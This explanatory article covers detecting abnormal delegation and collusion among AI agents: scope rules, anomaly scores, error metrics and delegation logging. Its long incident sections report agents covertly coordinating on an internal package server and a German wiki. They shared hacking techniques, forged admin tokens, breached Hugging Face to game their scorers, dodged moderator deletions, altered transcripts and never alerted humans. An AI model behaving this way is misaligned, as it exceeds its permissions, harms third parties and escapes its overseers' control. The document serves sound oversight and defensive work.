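# Detecting abnormal delegation and coordination among AI agents

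## Agents, delegation and authority

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as write text. The model receives instructions, calls a tool (to query a database, make a payment or send an email, for example), receives the result and makes the next call. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages or share resources while working. In many of these systems, one agent, the coordinator, splits a task and assigns the parts to the others.

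Detecting abnormal delegation and coordination means finding cases where agents delegate or coordinate beyond what the people in charge authorised. The problem arises partly because, as Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents*, engineers designed access control for human users, with explicit grants and fixed permissions, whereas agents pass work to other agents while a task is running. It became pressing in 2026, when agents twice turned out to be exchanging messages on boards that nobody had approved.

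### Delegation and scope

A delegation chain is the sequence of hand-offs from the person who made a request to the agent that acts on it. For each link, an overseer needs to know who is acting for whom and how much authority was passed on with the task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats these separately, using identity binding to establish who is acting for whom and delegation to limit how much authority is passed on.

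Scope is the set of actions, data and tools that an agent may use for a given task. Muruaga gives it a formal version with four parts: permitted resources *R*, permitted types of action *A*, permitted classes of data *D*, and a list *X* of actions that nobody may combine. When one agent delegates to another, the recipient gets the overlap between the giver's scope and the scope of its own role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

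The intersections keep only what both scopes allow, and the union keeps every prohibition from either. Permissions can therefore be lost along a chain but never regained, while prohibitions accumulate. The list *X* is included because permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, an agent allowed to read confidential documents and send external email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission.

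*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this narrowing "scope attenuation" and explains why it is hard to enforce in long chains. The server at the end of the chain has to verify the whole path back to the original user, but it interacts directly only with the last agent. If the chain crosses between organisations, they also need a common way of establishing identity.

Many hand-offs are looser than the formula. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes explicit delegation, which produces an artefact such as a token or a signed policy decision, from implicit delegation, where the system infers authority from an instruction or from the session so far. Implicit delegation is harder to check because there is no recorded grant to compare with the action, so a checker has to infer from the conversation what somebody meant to allow.

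Authority can also lapse. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes delegations that expire, that hold only under stated conditions, that need several approvers, or that allow only a fixed number *K* of onward hand-offs (*K* = 0 forbids passing the work on at all). In its worked example, a user named Bob delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent can open a design folder only while Bob may view the folder, his delegation is still valid, and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation that the folder belongs to. When the hour ends, the agent loses access even though nobody has changed the folder's own settings, so whether the agent is authorised to open the folder depends on when it does so.

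An agent whose task needs more than its scope allows may make a scope-expansion request, which asks a person, a system or another agent for permissions beyond its current scope. Such requests are often legitimate, but trying to take permissions that haven't been granted is a violation whether or not it succeeds. Muruaga uses a similar phrase, "delegated-scope expansion", differently, for a sub-agent that tries to use authority it never received, or for authority that spreads to further agents without narrowing.

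### Three layouts

How the agents connect determines which chains can arise. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, describe three common layouts.

In a round-robin arrangement, each agent processes the task and passes it to the next in a fixed order. The path is the same on every run, so a departure from it is easy to notice and trace to a particular agent. Small errors can still build up over many rounds, and a monitor that checks only the final output may miss them.

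In a system with a central coordinator (called an "orchestrator" in many papers), one agent chooses during the run which others to call and in what order. Two valid runs of the same task may therefore take different paths, so there is no single correct path to compare a run against. A bad plan from the coordinator also spreads to the other agents, even when each follows its specification exactly.

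The remaining layout combines a coordinator with a shared ledger that holds plans and intermediate results for all the agents. Magentic-One, a general-purpose system from Microsoft, works this way. Agents can influence one another through the ledger without exchanging messages. A misleading entry may lead to an unsafe tool call several rounds later, and a monitor that watches only direct messages will not connect the two.

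All three layouts can be drawn as a communication graph, with agents and tools as points and their messages, calls and hand-offs as directed links. He et al. use such a graph to compare the paths a system allows with the paths its agents take.

### An invented example: the invoice system

The following example is invented, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic. Each morning, an accounts clerk asks a system of five agents in the central-coordinator layout to process new invoices.

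| Agent | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Coordinator | Split the clerk's request, assign the parts and collect the results; it has no payment, database or email tools |
| Inbox | Read incoming invoices and extract their contents |
| Records | Look up suppliers, purchase orders and past invoices, without changing them |
| Payments | Pay suppliers already on file, up to 5,000 dollars per invoice |
| Mail | Send payment notices and queries to suppliers on file |

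Five agents form 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs, counting inbox-to-payments and payments-to-inbox separately. Eight pairs are authorised, because the coordinator may message each of the other four agents and each of them may message the coordinator. The other 12 are unauthorised, whatever the message contains.

In normal operation, the inbox agent extracts an invoice for 3,200 dollars, the records agent finds a matching order, the payments agent pays the invoice, and the mail agent notifies the supplier. The coordinator assigns each step and receives the result. The delegation chain for the payment runs from the clerk to the coordinator to the payments agent. Suppose the clerk may approve invoices of up to 20,000 dollars. The coordinator holds that authority so that it can pass it on, but the payments agent's role is limited to 5,000 dollars, and the lower limit applies. The other four agents may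 not delegate further.

### What there is to detect

A delegation chain is unexpected if it uses one of the 12 unauthorised pairs, as when the inbox agent tells the payments agent directly to pay an invoice. Chains can also go wrong when every pair is allowed. If the coordinator orders a payment on a morning when the clerk has asked for nothing, the hand-off looks proper, but no person started the chain. In Ibrahim and Li's model, every valid chain has to begin with a user who may access the resource. Chains can also grow too long. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of how to operate agent systems, mentions agents that keep delegating to sub-agents until the system reaches its recursion limit or times out.

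Requests for wider scope need to be judged differently, by whether the task explains them. When an invoice for 7,400 dollars arrives, the payments agent may ask the clerk to raise its limit for that one payment, which is how the system should work. A request for a permanent limit of 50,000 dollars is harder to explain by the task, as is a request to change suppliers' bank details or one sent to the coordinator after the clerk has refused it. An alarm on every request would penalise agents for asking permission, which operators want them to do.

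Authorised coordination is cooperation between agents through channels and for purposes that the operator has approved. Collusion is cooperation toward an end the operator did not approve, and secret collusion is also hidden from the operator. Suppose the coordinator and the payments agent split a 9,600-dollar bill into two payments of 4,800 dollars. The two agents are authorised to message each other and each payment is under the limit, but splitting the bill bypasses the clerk's approval. If the agents also record the halves as unrelated invoices, the collusion is secret. It cannot be detected by examining either payment alone.

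### Baseline, score and threshold

*Anomaly detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a standard survey, defines the field as the search for "patterns in data that do not conform to expected behavior". In practice, a detector needs a baseline record of normal behaviour, a score for how far a new case departs from that baseline, and a threshold above which it raises an alert.

Suppose the coordinator sends the records agent an average of 40 messages an hour, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around that average) of 5. If it sends 62 in one hour, that count is (62 − 40) / 5 = 4.4 standard deviations above average. This score would trigger an alert at a threshold of 3 but not at a threshold of 5. Lowering the threshold catches more misconduct but also causes more false alarms when agents are just busy.

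Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* recommends a separate baseline for each workflow. It suggests tracking message rates, response times, error rates for each pair of agents, and changes in which agents communicate with each other. According to the guidance, operators who turn on detection before collecting a baseline get too many false alarms or miss anomalies.

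Scores can also come from the text of messages or from the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. Some detectors use an activation probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal numerical state.

### Unusual, unauthorised and harmful

A high score means only that something is unusual. In the invoice system, something can be unusual, unauthorised or harmful without being either of the other two.

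- Unusual only: at the end of the financial year the coordinator sends the records agent 400 look-ups in an hour, ten times the normal number. Every look-up is within scope and the clerk wanted them all.
- Unauthorised only: since the day of installation the mail agent has asked the records agent directly how to spell suppliers' names. The pair is not among the eight, but the habit does no damage, and it is part of the baseline.
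- Harmful only: a supplier on file bills 4,800 dollars for goods it never delivered, against a genuine order. The payment follows the usual path and stays within every permission, and the money is gone.

Security practice has long distinguished between some of these. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, defines an incident as a violation, or imminent threat of violation, of security policies or standard practices. A user can cause one without malice, for example by mistyping an address and trying to connect to the wrong system. The definition also covers authorised users who misuse their privileges or try to gain more.

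Harm that follows a normal path is a problem in practice as well as in theory. He et al. tested an email assistant in which one agent classifies incoming mail and another can answer it. An attacker's email could trick the assistant into sending a false reply along the same path as a legitimate automatic reply. To tell the two replies apart, the monitor had to examine the agents' actions and the content of the messages.

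Papers define "anomaly" differently. Wang and colleagues apply the word to anything before, during or after a run that interrupts the task or keeps it from finishing properly, including a made-up answer. Read literally, this definition might not cover an agent that copied a confidential file elsewhere while completing its task. A detection rate for "anomalies" therefore means little unless readers know which cases the testers labelled as anomalous.

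### Measuring errors

Take a detector tested on 1,010 invented cases, of which 10 are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 8 | 50 | 58 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 950 | 952 |
| Total | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags (8 of 10, or 80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags (50 of 1,000, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful (8 of 58, or about 14%). Some tests apply the same formulas to unauthorised cases instead of harmful ones.

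Precision depends on how common harmful cases are. If there were 100 harmful cases instead of 10, the same detector, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, would raise 80 correct alerts and 50 false ones, for a precision of about 62%. Tests that use equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases can therefore make precision look far higher than it would be in a system where nearly all traffic is harmless.

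These three figures are all measured at a single threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it does not show how many false alarms an operator will face at the threshold in use.

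## Two unauthorised message boards in 2026 and how they were noticed

In the invoice system, 8 of the 20 ordered pairs of agents may exchange messages. In the two cases that came to light in 2026, no pair was authorised to. OpenAI was running many agents in parallel, each on its own task, and did not intend agents on different tasks to communicate, but they exchanged messages for weeks. Any message between two of them was unauthorised whatever it contained, so nobody needed a baseline to establish that.

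One group of agents used a package server inside OpenAI as a message board, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The other group used a nearly abandoned German wiki. In both cases, people saw the messages early but did not realise how much they mattered.

### May and June: notes on a package server

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to isolate them from other systems and the open internet. Many tasks need software packages, so OpenAI let the agents fetch them from an internal server running Artifactory, JFrog's package repository. Agents in separate sandboxes used this same server, so they could leave things there for one another, much as agents do in Magentic-One's shared ledger.

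According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents first wrote a file to the server on 20 April. The first note meant for other agents came on 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On 13 May other agents came across notes like this one and began adding their own.

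OpenAI had given all of them the same credentials for the server, which let them post notes without breaking into anything. An access check would therefore have allowed every note.

Around 26 May, an internal team directly observed an agent using the board and other agents reaching the internet where OpenAI did not allow it. This is the earliest human sighting in OpenAI's account, which does not say what the team concluded or whom it told. The posting continued, and OpenAI found the first confirmed two-way exchange on 17 June, on a second Artifactory server. By 26 June, agents were sharing hacking techniques on the board and had gained administrator rights over the package server.

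On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a series of attempts to find which network services on other machines respond. Responders traced the sweep to an evaluation called ExploitGym and found that its agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a way into the network. This diagnosis was largely right. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

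OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. A plausible one is that ExploitGym tests whether agents can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, so responders would expect its traffic to look hostile. They may have thought the test explained the alert once they had traced it there, even though it did not explain why agents in separate runs were helping one another.

### July: the outage and the new board

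Heavy agent traffic continued until the Artifactory server stopped responding late on 4 July, and an alert followed on 5 July. This time the responders found an administrator-level compromise, including an unauthorised user account and unauthorised repositories. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days OpenAI blocked the vulnerable routes, started a rebuilt server and reported the vulnerability to JFrog.

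According to OpenAI, the leaders of incident detection and response did not yet know that the board existed or understand why the communication among agents was significant. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but this information had evidently not reached the leaders, who treated the episode as a server fault.

Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 16:01 UTC on 8 July agents were posting to a new board on the rebuilt server. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI notes that this model had been in training while the earlier board was active. Replacing the server had erased the old messages, but the model still tended to look for other agents and write to them.

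On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI lists no alert of its own between 5 and 19 July.

### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company says that its anomaly-detection pipeline flagged the attack. The pipeline uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise in security telemetry (the stream of logs and measurements from the company's systems). It detected the attack from a correlation among several signals rather than from any single event.

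Hugging Face then ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions to reconstruct the timeline and identify which credentials the attacker had touched. It says this took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

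Hugging Face recognised an autonomous system working through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, but did not know which model was behind it or that the agents were coordinating through a message board. Its disclosure does not give the time of the first alert or the pipeline's false-alarm rate, so the case shows that the method worked once but provides little evidence of how well it works in general.

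OpenAI puts the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and the agents lost access on 13 July. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that signals reached people too slowly that weekend.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual identity-related calls (requests to the systems that control accounts and permissions) from roles belonging to the internal Artifactory service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced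 two of them. Hugging Face had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

Separate activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the 19 July alert. By OpenAI's account, that activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI found the connection because agents in the same evaluation happened to set off this alert, six days after the attack had ended and 68 days after the first note.

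The three automated alerts concerned a port sweep, an outage and identity calls. Communication between agents did not trigger any of them, although OpenAI says the reasoning monitors it now runs would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

### What METR and Redwood found

OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the July board: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they count roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, an average of nearly 600 an hour. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

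Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board, not counting files. Most agents did not take part, however. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and the 1,200 that participated were at most 6% of them, assuming a total of at least 20,000.

Many of the participants had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the program that scored their work operated, so that they could trick it. OpenAI says more simply that they were looking for solutions online. The difference matters for detection because a monitor built to catch agents stealing answers could miss agents studying the scorer.

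The largest category of messages was information and ideas (about 37,000), followed by questions and requests (about 19,000). Only about 3,800 messages were explicit coordination. A detector that looked only for orders would have missed most of the traffic, including much of what made the board useful to the agents.

#### One coordinator

One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big] (the investigators replaced part of the name), became an important coordinator. It arrived about ten hours after the board started, with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder handed over its notes, and PHASEONE[big] began assigning work to other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and that its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators took over.

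PHASEONE[big] influenced agents beyond those that read its messages, because agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. The investigators drew 30 agent runs at random and found that 9 (30%) had at some point received an assignment that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 17% to 48%.

These were delegation chains that no person had started. PHASEONE[big] had no authority to pass on, so under the overlap rule its recipients gained none, but they did the work anyway. Some agents may have mistaken requests on the board for instructions, and one OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents' training in collaboration could explain this.

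Participation in the attack also rose abruptly on 11 July, from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90%, after one agent showed a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

None of the agents alerted a human. The investigators searched the transcripts and found between three and six that had considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it. An operator who relied on agents to report one another would have received no warning.

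#### How they investigated, and the limits

The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They worked mainly from a copy of 1.2 million entries from the part of the server that held the main board, which they pieced together into separate messages and files. They also used about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs, with the chain of thought included, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. To check coverage, they looked for the runs that had written 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Some transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that they could read a little over 90% of the activity.

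There was too much text for any team to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They say these agents were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself involved in the incident, running about 5% of the agents on the board. Wijk and colleagues found no specific case of it lying in its analysis but are not confident that they would have noticed. The evidence is also weaker because agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, in what appeared to be small tests.

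OpenAI did not pay METR and Redwood for their investigation, but it supplied about $400,000 of computing credits. It could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance to exclude the boards of May and June, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. OpenAI's own account is therefore the main source on the alerts and the decisions about them. OpenAI says it engaged CrowdStrike and other outside advisers to validate key findings, but the investigation did not include confirming the claims in OpenAI's report. The investigators admit that they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting such investigations, but they stand by their conclusions.

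The transcript set includes only agents that used the board or took part in the intrusion. This is a serious gap for anyone building a detector, because the set doesn't show how often other agents did similar things and so can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate for any signal.

### Signals in the package-server case

Some of the signals below were seen at the time. Others appear in OpenAI's account only as later reconstruction.

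| Signal | Available from | Response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agents writing files to a server meant for fetching packages | 20 April | None on record |
| Notes addressed to other agents | 12 May | A team saw board activity around 26 May; posting continued |
| Port sweep from an evaluation | 27 June | Responders found the board and let the run continue |
| Server overload | 4 July | Responders found a compromise and rebuilt the server |
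| A new board on the rebuilt server | 8 July | None on record |
| Hundreds of agents turning to one outside target | 11 July | None on record at OpenAI |
| Unusual identity calls | 19 July | Responders began stopping the runs within six hours |

By 20 July, the part of the server that held the main board contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million were messages or fragments of files. Wijk and colleagues examined the rest with help from an OpenAI researcher, and their first impression was that fewer than 5% of those entries came from ordinary use. A random sample of a few dozen entries would probably have shown that the server was no longer doing its normal job.

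The messages were also easy to recognise, because agents on the main board began nearly all of them with the same two letters. A rule that searched for those letters would have found this board and little else. Agents had started a different board in another part of the same server about five hours earlier, and they also exchanged some files through outside services. A more durable rule would detect when agents in separate runs repeatedly write entries and read one another's, whatever format they use.

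ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved: (0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. An overseer with limited time could therefore start with agents that had been stuck for a long while, although most such agents may do nothing wrong.

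### The German wiki

The second board became publicly known on 4 September 2026, when Reuters described a report by a group of outside researchers. The group included Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader turned AI researcher. In late August the group had searched the open web for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour and found DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, full of messages between agents.

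On their website, collusion.wiki, the researchers count about 18,000 posts by agents across several sites, with about 17,000 edits on DSEWiki alone. The agents seem to have been doing timed research tasks. Each received a series of questions, usually five, with plenty of time for the first and sometimes only about a minute for each of the rest. They were supposed to read the web without writing to it. Many got questions that other agents had already answered, which made shared notes useful, and the agents used the wiki to ask for answers and pool results.

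Software developer Simon Willison gives the main dates in his weblog summary of the report. Agents made test edits on another wiki on 11 May and began posting lists of links on DSEWiki on 24 May. On 2 June a human moderator noticed the posts and removed them as spam. Activity rose sharply from 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June agents detected that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. The edits stopped on 22 June, except for a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

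#### Were they OpenAI's agents?

Many of the agents put "OpenAI" or "OAI" in the names they chose, but this is weak evidence because anyone can type a name into a wiki. Network records are harder to fake. The researchers found that 98.5% of the apparent agent edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses heavily. Many other companies also use Azure, but within minutes of an edit, the same page was usually visited from addresses that OpenAI publishes for its web-fetching tool.

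An outside customer could still have been running OpenAI's models on Azure. The researchers think this unlikely because the activity involved more than 3,700 self-chosen agent names over six weeks, which would have been an unusual and expensive project for a customer. They also found visits that looked human from 13 addresses registered to OpenAI, beginning on 21 June. The agents stopped posting on 22 June. The researchers attribute another 42 addresses to OpenAI employees on the weaker evidence that the browsing looked similar.

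According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. A spokesperson told Reuters that OpenAI had disclosed relevant incidents in good faith, and that the wiki activity did not belong in a report on the Hugging Face incident because the two were unrelated. The researchers also believe that the agents on the wiki were not the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

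The evidence is thinner for other sites. Fortune (2026) later reported that the researchers had found likely OpenAI agents on several more websites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a group of volunteers who had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, and nobody has linked most of the new sites to a company. As of 10 September, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki and was promising a framework for disclosing similar events.

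#### How far the wiki departed from its baseline

DSEWiki received 20 edits in the ten years before the agents arrived, or about 0.038 a week. In the week from 16 June it received about 13,000, roughly 340,000 times the earlier weekly average. An alarm set anywhere from three edits a week to several thousand would have gone off.

A threshold as low as three edits a week would also have caught the start. If edits arrived independently at the old rate, the chance of three or more in a given week would be about 0.038³ / 6, or 9 in a million, which is about one false alarm every 2,000 years. People often save a page several times in one sitting, so real edits are not independent. But even if all 20 old edits had come in bursts of three, they would have caused only six false alarms in a decade.

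Such an alarm would have gone off by 30 May, three days before the clean-up of 2 June and 17 days before the surge. The researchers report agent edits on 26 of the 30 days up to the stop on 22 June, so at most four days had no edits, and at least three of the first seven days had some. The moderator would have learned only that the wiki was unusually busy, and might still have taken the posts for spam.

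#### Signals in the wiki case

The wiki's owners and OpenAI could each see part of what was happening.

- **Edits and deletions, visible to the wiki's owners.** The moderator saw the posts on 2 June but treated them as spam. The backup pages of 19 June were better evidence of coordination, because the agents were warning one another about the deletions and adapting to them.
- **Names and addresses, visible to the wiki's owners.** Thousands of differently named authors were writing from one cloud provider, and many of the names pointed to the same company.
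- **Outgoing traffic, visible to OpenAI.** The researchers counted 380,901 requests from OpenAI's fetching tool in June, an average of nearly 12,700 a day. A count of requests by destination could have shown a forgotten wiki rising from almost nothing. Agents on unrelated questions were also opening the same obscure pages.
- **Repeated answers, visible to OpenAI.** Agents that had to answer in about a minute could look up what others had already found. A comparison of their answers with pages they had just read might have revealed this, though an agent that had used its waiting time well would also answer quickly.

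If the researchers have identified the visitors correctly, OpenAI employees were reading the wiki from 21 June. The posting stopped within a day, which suggests that somebody recognised the problem. Six days later, OpenAI's on-call staff found agents using Artifactory as a message board and advised that the run could continue. OpenAI's technical report does not mention the wiki, so it is unclear from the report whether the on-call staff knew that colleagues had just seen agents do much the same thing there.

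## Recording who asked whom to do what

When Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the July board, much of their work went into recovering facts that a fuller log would have recorded. They had approximate start and end times for each agent run but no times for single actions, and OpenAI told them it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the times instead and checked their estimates against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. To find out who had written a message, they had to search the transcripts for the action that wrote it. An operator who wants to catch a bad hand-off on the day it happens needs a log that records the time of each action and the author of each message from the start.

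### A complete record

For every hand-off and tool call, the log needs the sender, the receiver, the time, the task, the parent task it came from, the original requester, the permissions in force, the tool call and the result. In the invented invoice system, the record for the 3,200-dollar payment could look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 09:03:52 |
| Sender | Payments agent, run 118 |
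| Receiver | Payment service |
| Task | T9: pay invoice 881 |
| Parent task | T8 |
| Original requester | Accounts clerk |
| Permissions in force | Pay suppliers on file, up to 5,000 dollars per invoice; no onward delegation |
| Tool call | Pay supplier 17 the sum of 3,200 dollars |
| Result | Paid, reference P-552 |

The permissions field should hold a copy of the permissions in force at 09:03:52. If the clerk raises the limit for one payment and the old limit returns an hour later, an investigator who looks up the current settings will see the wrong figure. The result field should also record refusals. A refused payment never reaches the accounts, so the log may be the only evidence that an agent tried to make it.

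The payments agent dealt only with the coordinator, so its record also has to carry the original requester and the parent task. These two fields let an investigator get back to the clerk:

| Time | Sender | Receiver | Task | Parent task | Payment limit (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| 09:00:05 | Clerk | Coordinator | T1 | None | 20,000 |
| 09:03:40 | Coordinator | Payments agent | T8 | T1 | 5,000 |
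| 09:03:52 | Payments agent | Payment service | T9 | T8 | 5,000 |

In the real log, dozens of other records would lie between these three. The parent of the payment record, T9, is T8, and the parent of T8 is T1. T1 has no parent and its sender is a person, so the chain runs from the clerk to the coordinator to the payments agent. Timestamps alone would not establish this, because if two clerks had made requests in the same minute, the coordinator's next message could be acting on either request. If T8 were missing, the payment record would still include the clerk's name, but nobody could tell whether the coordinator or the inbox agent had ordered the payment.

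### Identities and delegated tokens

The sender field is unreliable if agents fill in their own names, because any agent can then claim to be the coordinator. The usual remedy is to give each agent a cryptographic key that it uses to prove its identity on every call. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, lists several existing standards that could be used for this, including SPIFFE, a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running programs.

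A separate identity proves which program held the key when the call arrived, but not whom the agent was working for or whether a malicious email had taken over its instructions. Booth and colleagues also ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. For tracing, each run needs its own identity, because 200 copies of the payments agent working under one name would be indistinguishable in the log.

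A delegated token also records who made the request. OAuth is a widely used standard in which an authorisation server issues tokens that programs present to get access to a service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), also known as RFC 8693, sets out how a program can trade one token for another as work passes from one program to the next.

In the invoice system, the coordinator would send the server two tokens: a subject token for the clerk, on whose behalf it works, and an actor token for itself. The server checks both and issues a new token that covers the pair. The coordinator passes this on with the task, and the payments agent makes a similar exchange before it calls the payment service. The final token would contain something like this:

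```
{
  "sub": "clerk",
  "scope": "pay-invoices-up-to-5000",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent-run-118",
    "act": { "sub": "coordinator" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" is the person represented. The outer "act" holds the current actor, and the nested one holds the actor before it.

RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, where the new token carries only the clerk's identity. The payment service then cannot distinguish the agent from the clerk, and its log will show that the clerk made the payment personally. An operator who cares about attribution should require an actor token at every exchange.

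If the authorisation server is sound, a delegated token proves that the server accepted this agent as acting for this clerk within this scope. It does not prove that the clerk wanted invoice 881 paid. There are other gaps:

- **Earlier actors don't count in access decisions.** Jones calls them "informational only". If the inbox agent appeared in the middle of a payment chain, a service that followed the standard could not refuse the payment on that ground, though a monitor could still raise an alert.
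- **Revocation does not automatically travel down the chain.** An exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If the clerk cancels the request at 09:05, the payments agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the operator has built something to withdraw it.
- **A valid signature shows only that somebody had the signing key.** OpenAI reports that its agents obtained Artifactory's signing key and forged an administrator token, which the server accepted.

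A service at the end of the chain also cannot check from the nested names that the hand-offs took place in that order. A server that combined tokens from two unrelated jobs could sign a chain that never existed. *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft, notes that RFC 8693 has no standardised way to preserve and validate the path across several exchanges, and proposes six profiles, or sets of rules, for doing so. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) also defines six, which differ in how much of the chain a recipient sees, from the full path down to the current actor alone. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the narrower problem that different kinds of token describe actors differently and have no common label for whether an actor is a person, an agent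 or some other program.

All of these are drafts, and IETF drafts lapse unless somebody renews them. NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Its concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk due in November. NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, is still inviting comments, and its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), lists a draft project description as a future step. The first phase would cover agents inside an enterprise and exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not help the owners of a wiki work out whose agents were editing it.

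### What a shared credential hides

OpenAI's package server had a much more basic problem than any of these: by design, many research workloads shared the same Artifactory credential. An entry under that credential showed that one of them had written or read a file, but not which one. Nobody could therefore have used the credential to identify the sender or reader of a message and draw a communication graph, however carefully the server logged its use. A shared credential also makes it hard to stop one agent, because withdrawing it cuts off all the others.

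The agents signed many of their messages, but with names they had made up. Wijk and colleagues at first thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name, used mostly for the coordinator PHASEONE[big] and originally for the founder of the board. The investigators could establish authorship because OpenAI had kept the full text of the runs. A simple search for the board's location found 1,196 transcripts, and they could match messages on the board with actions in those transcripts.

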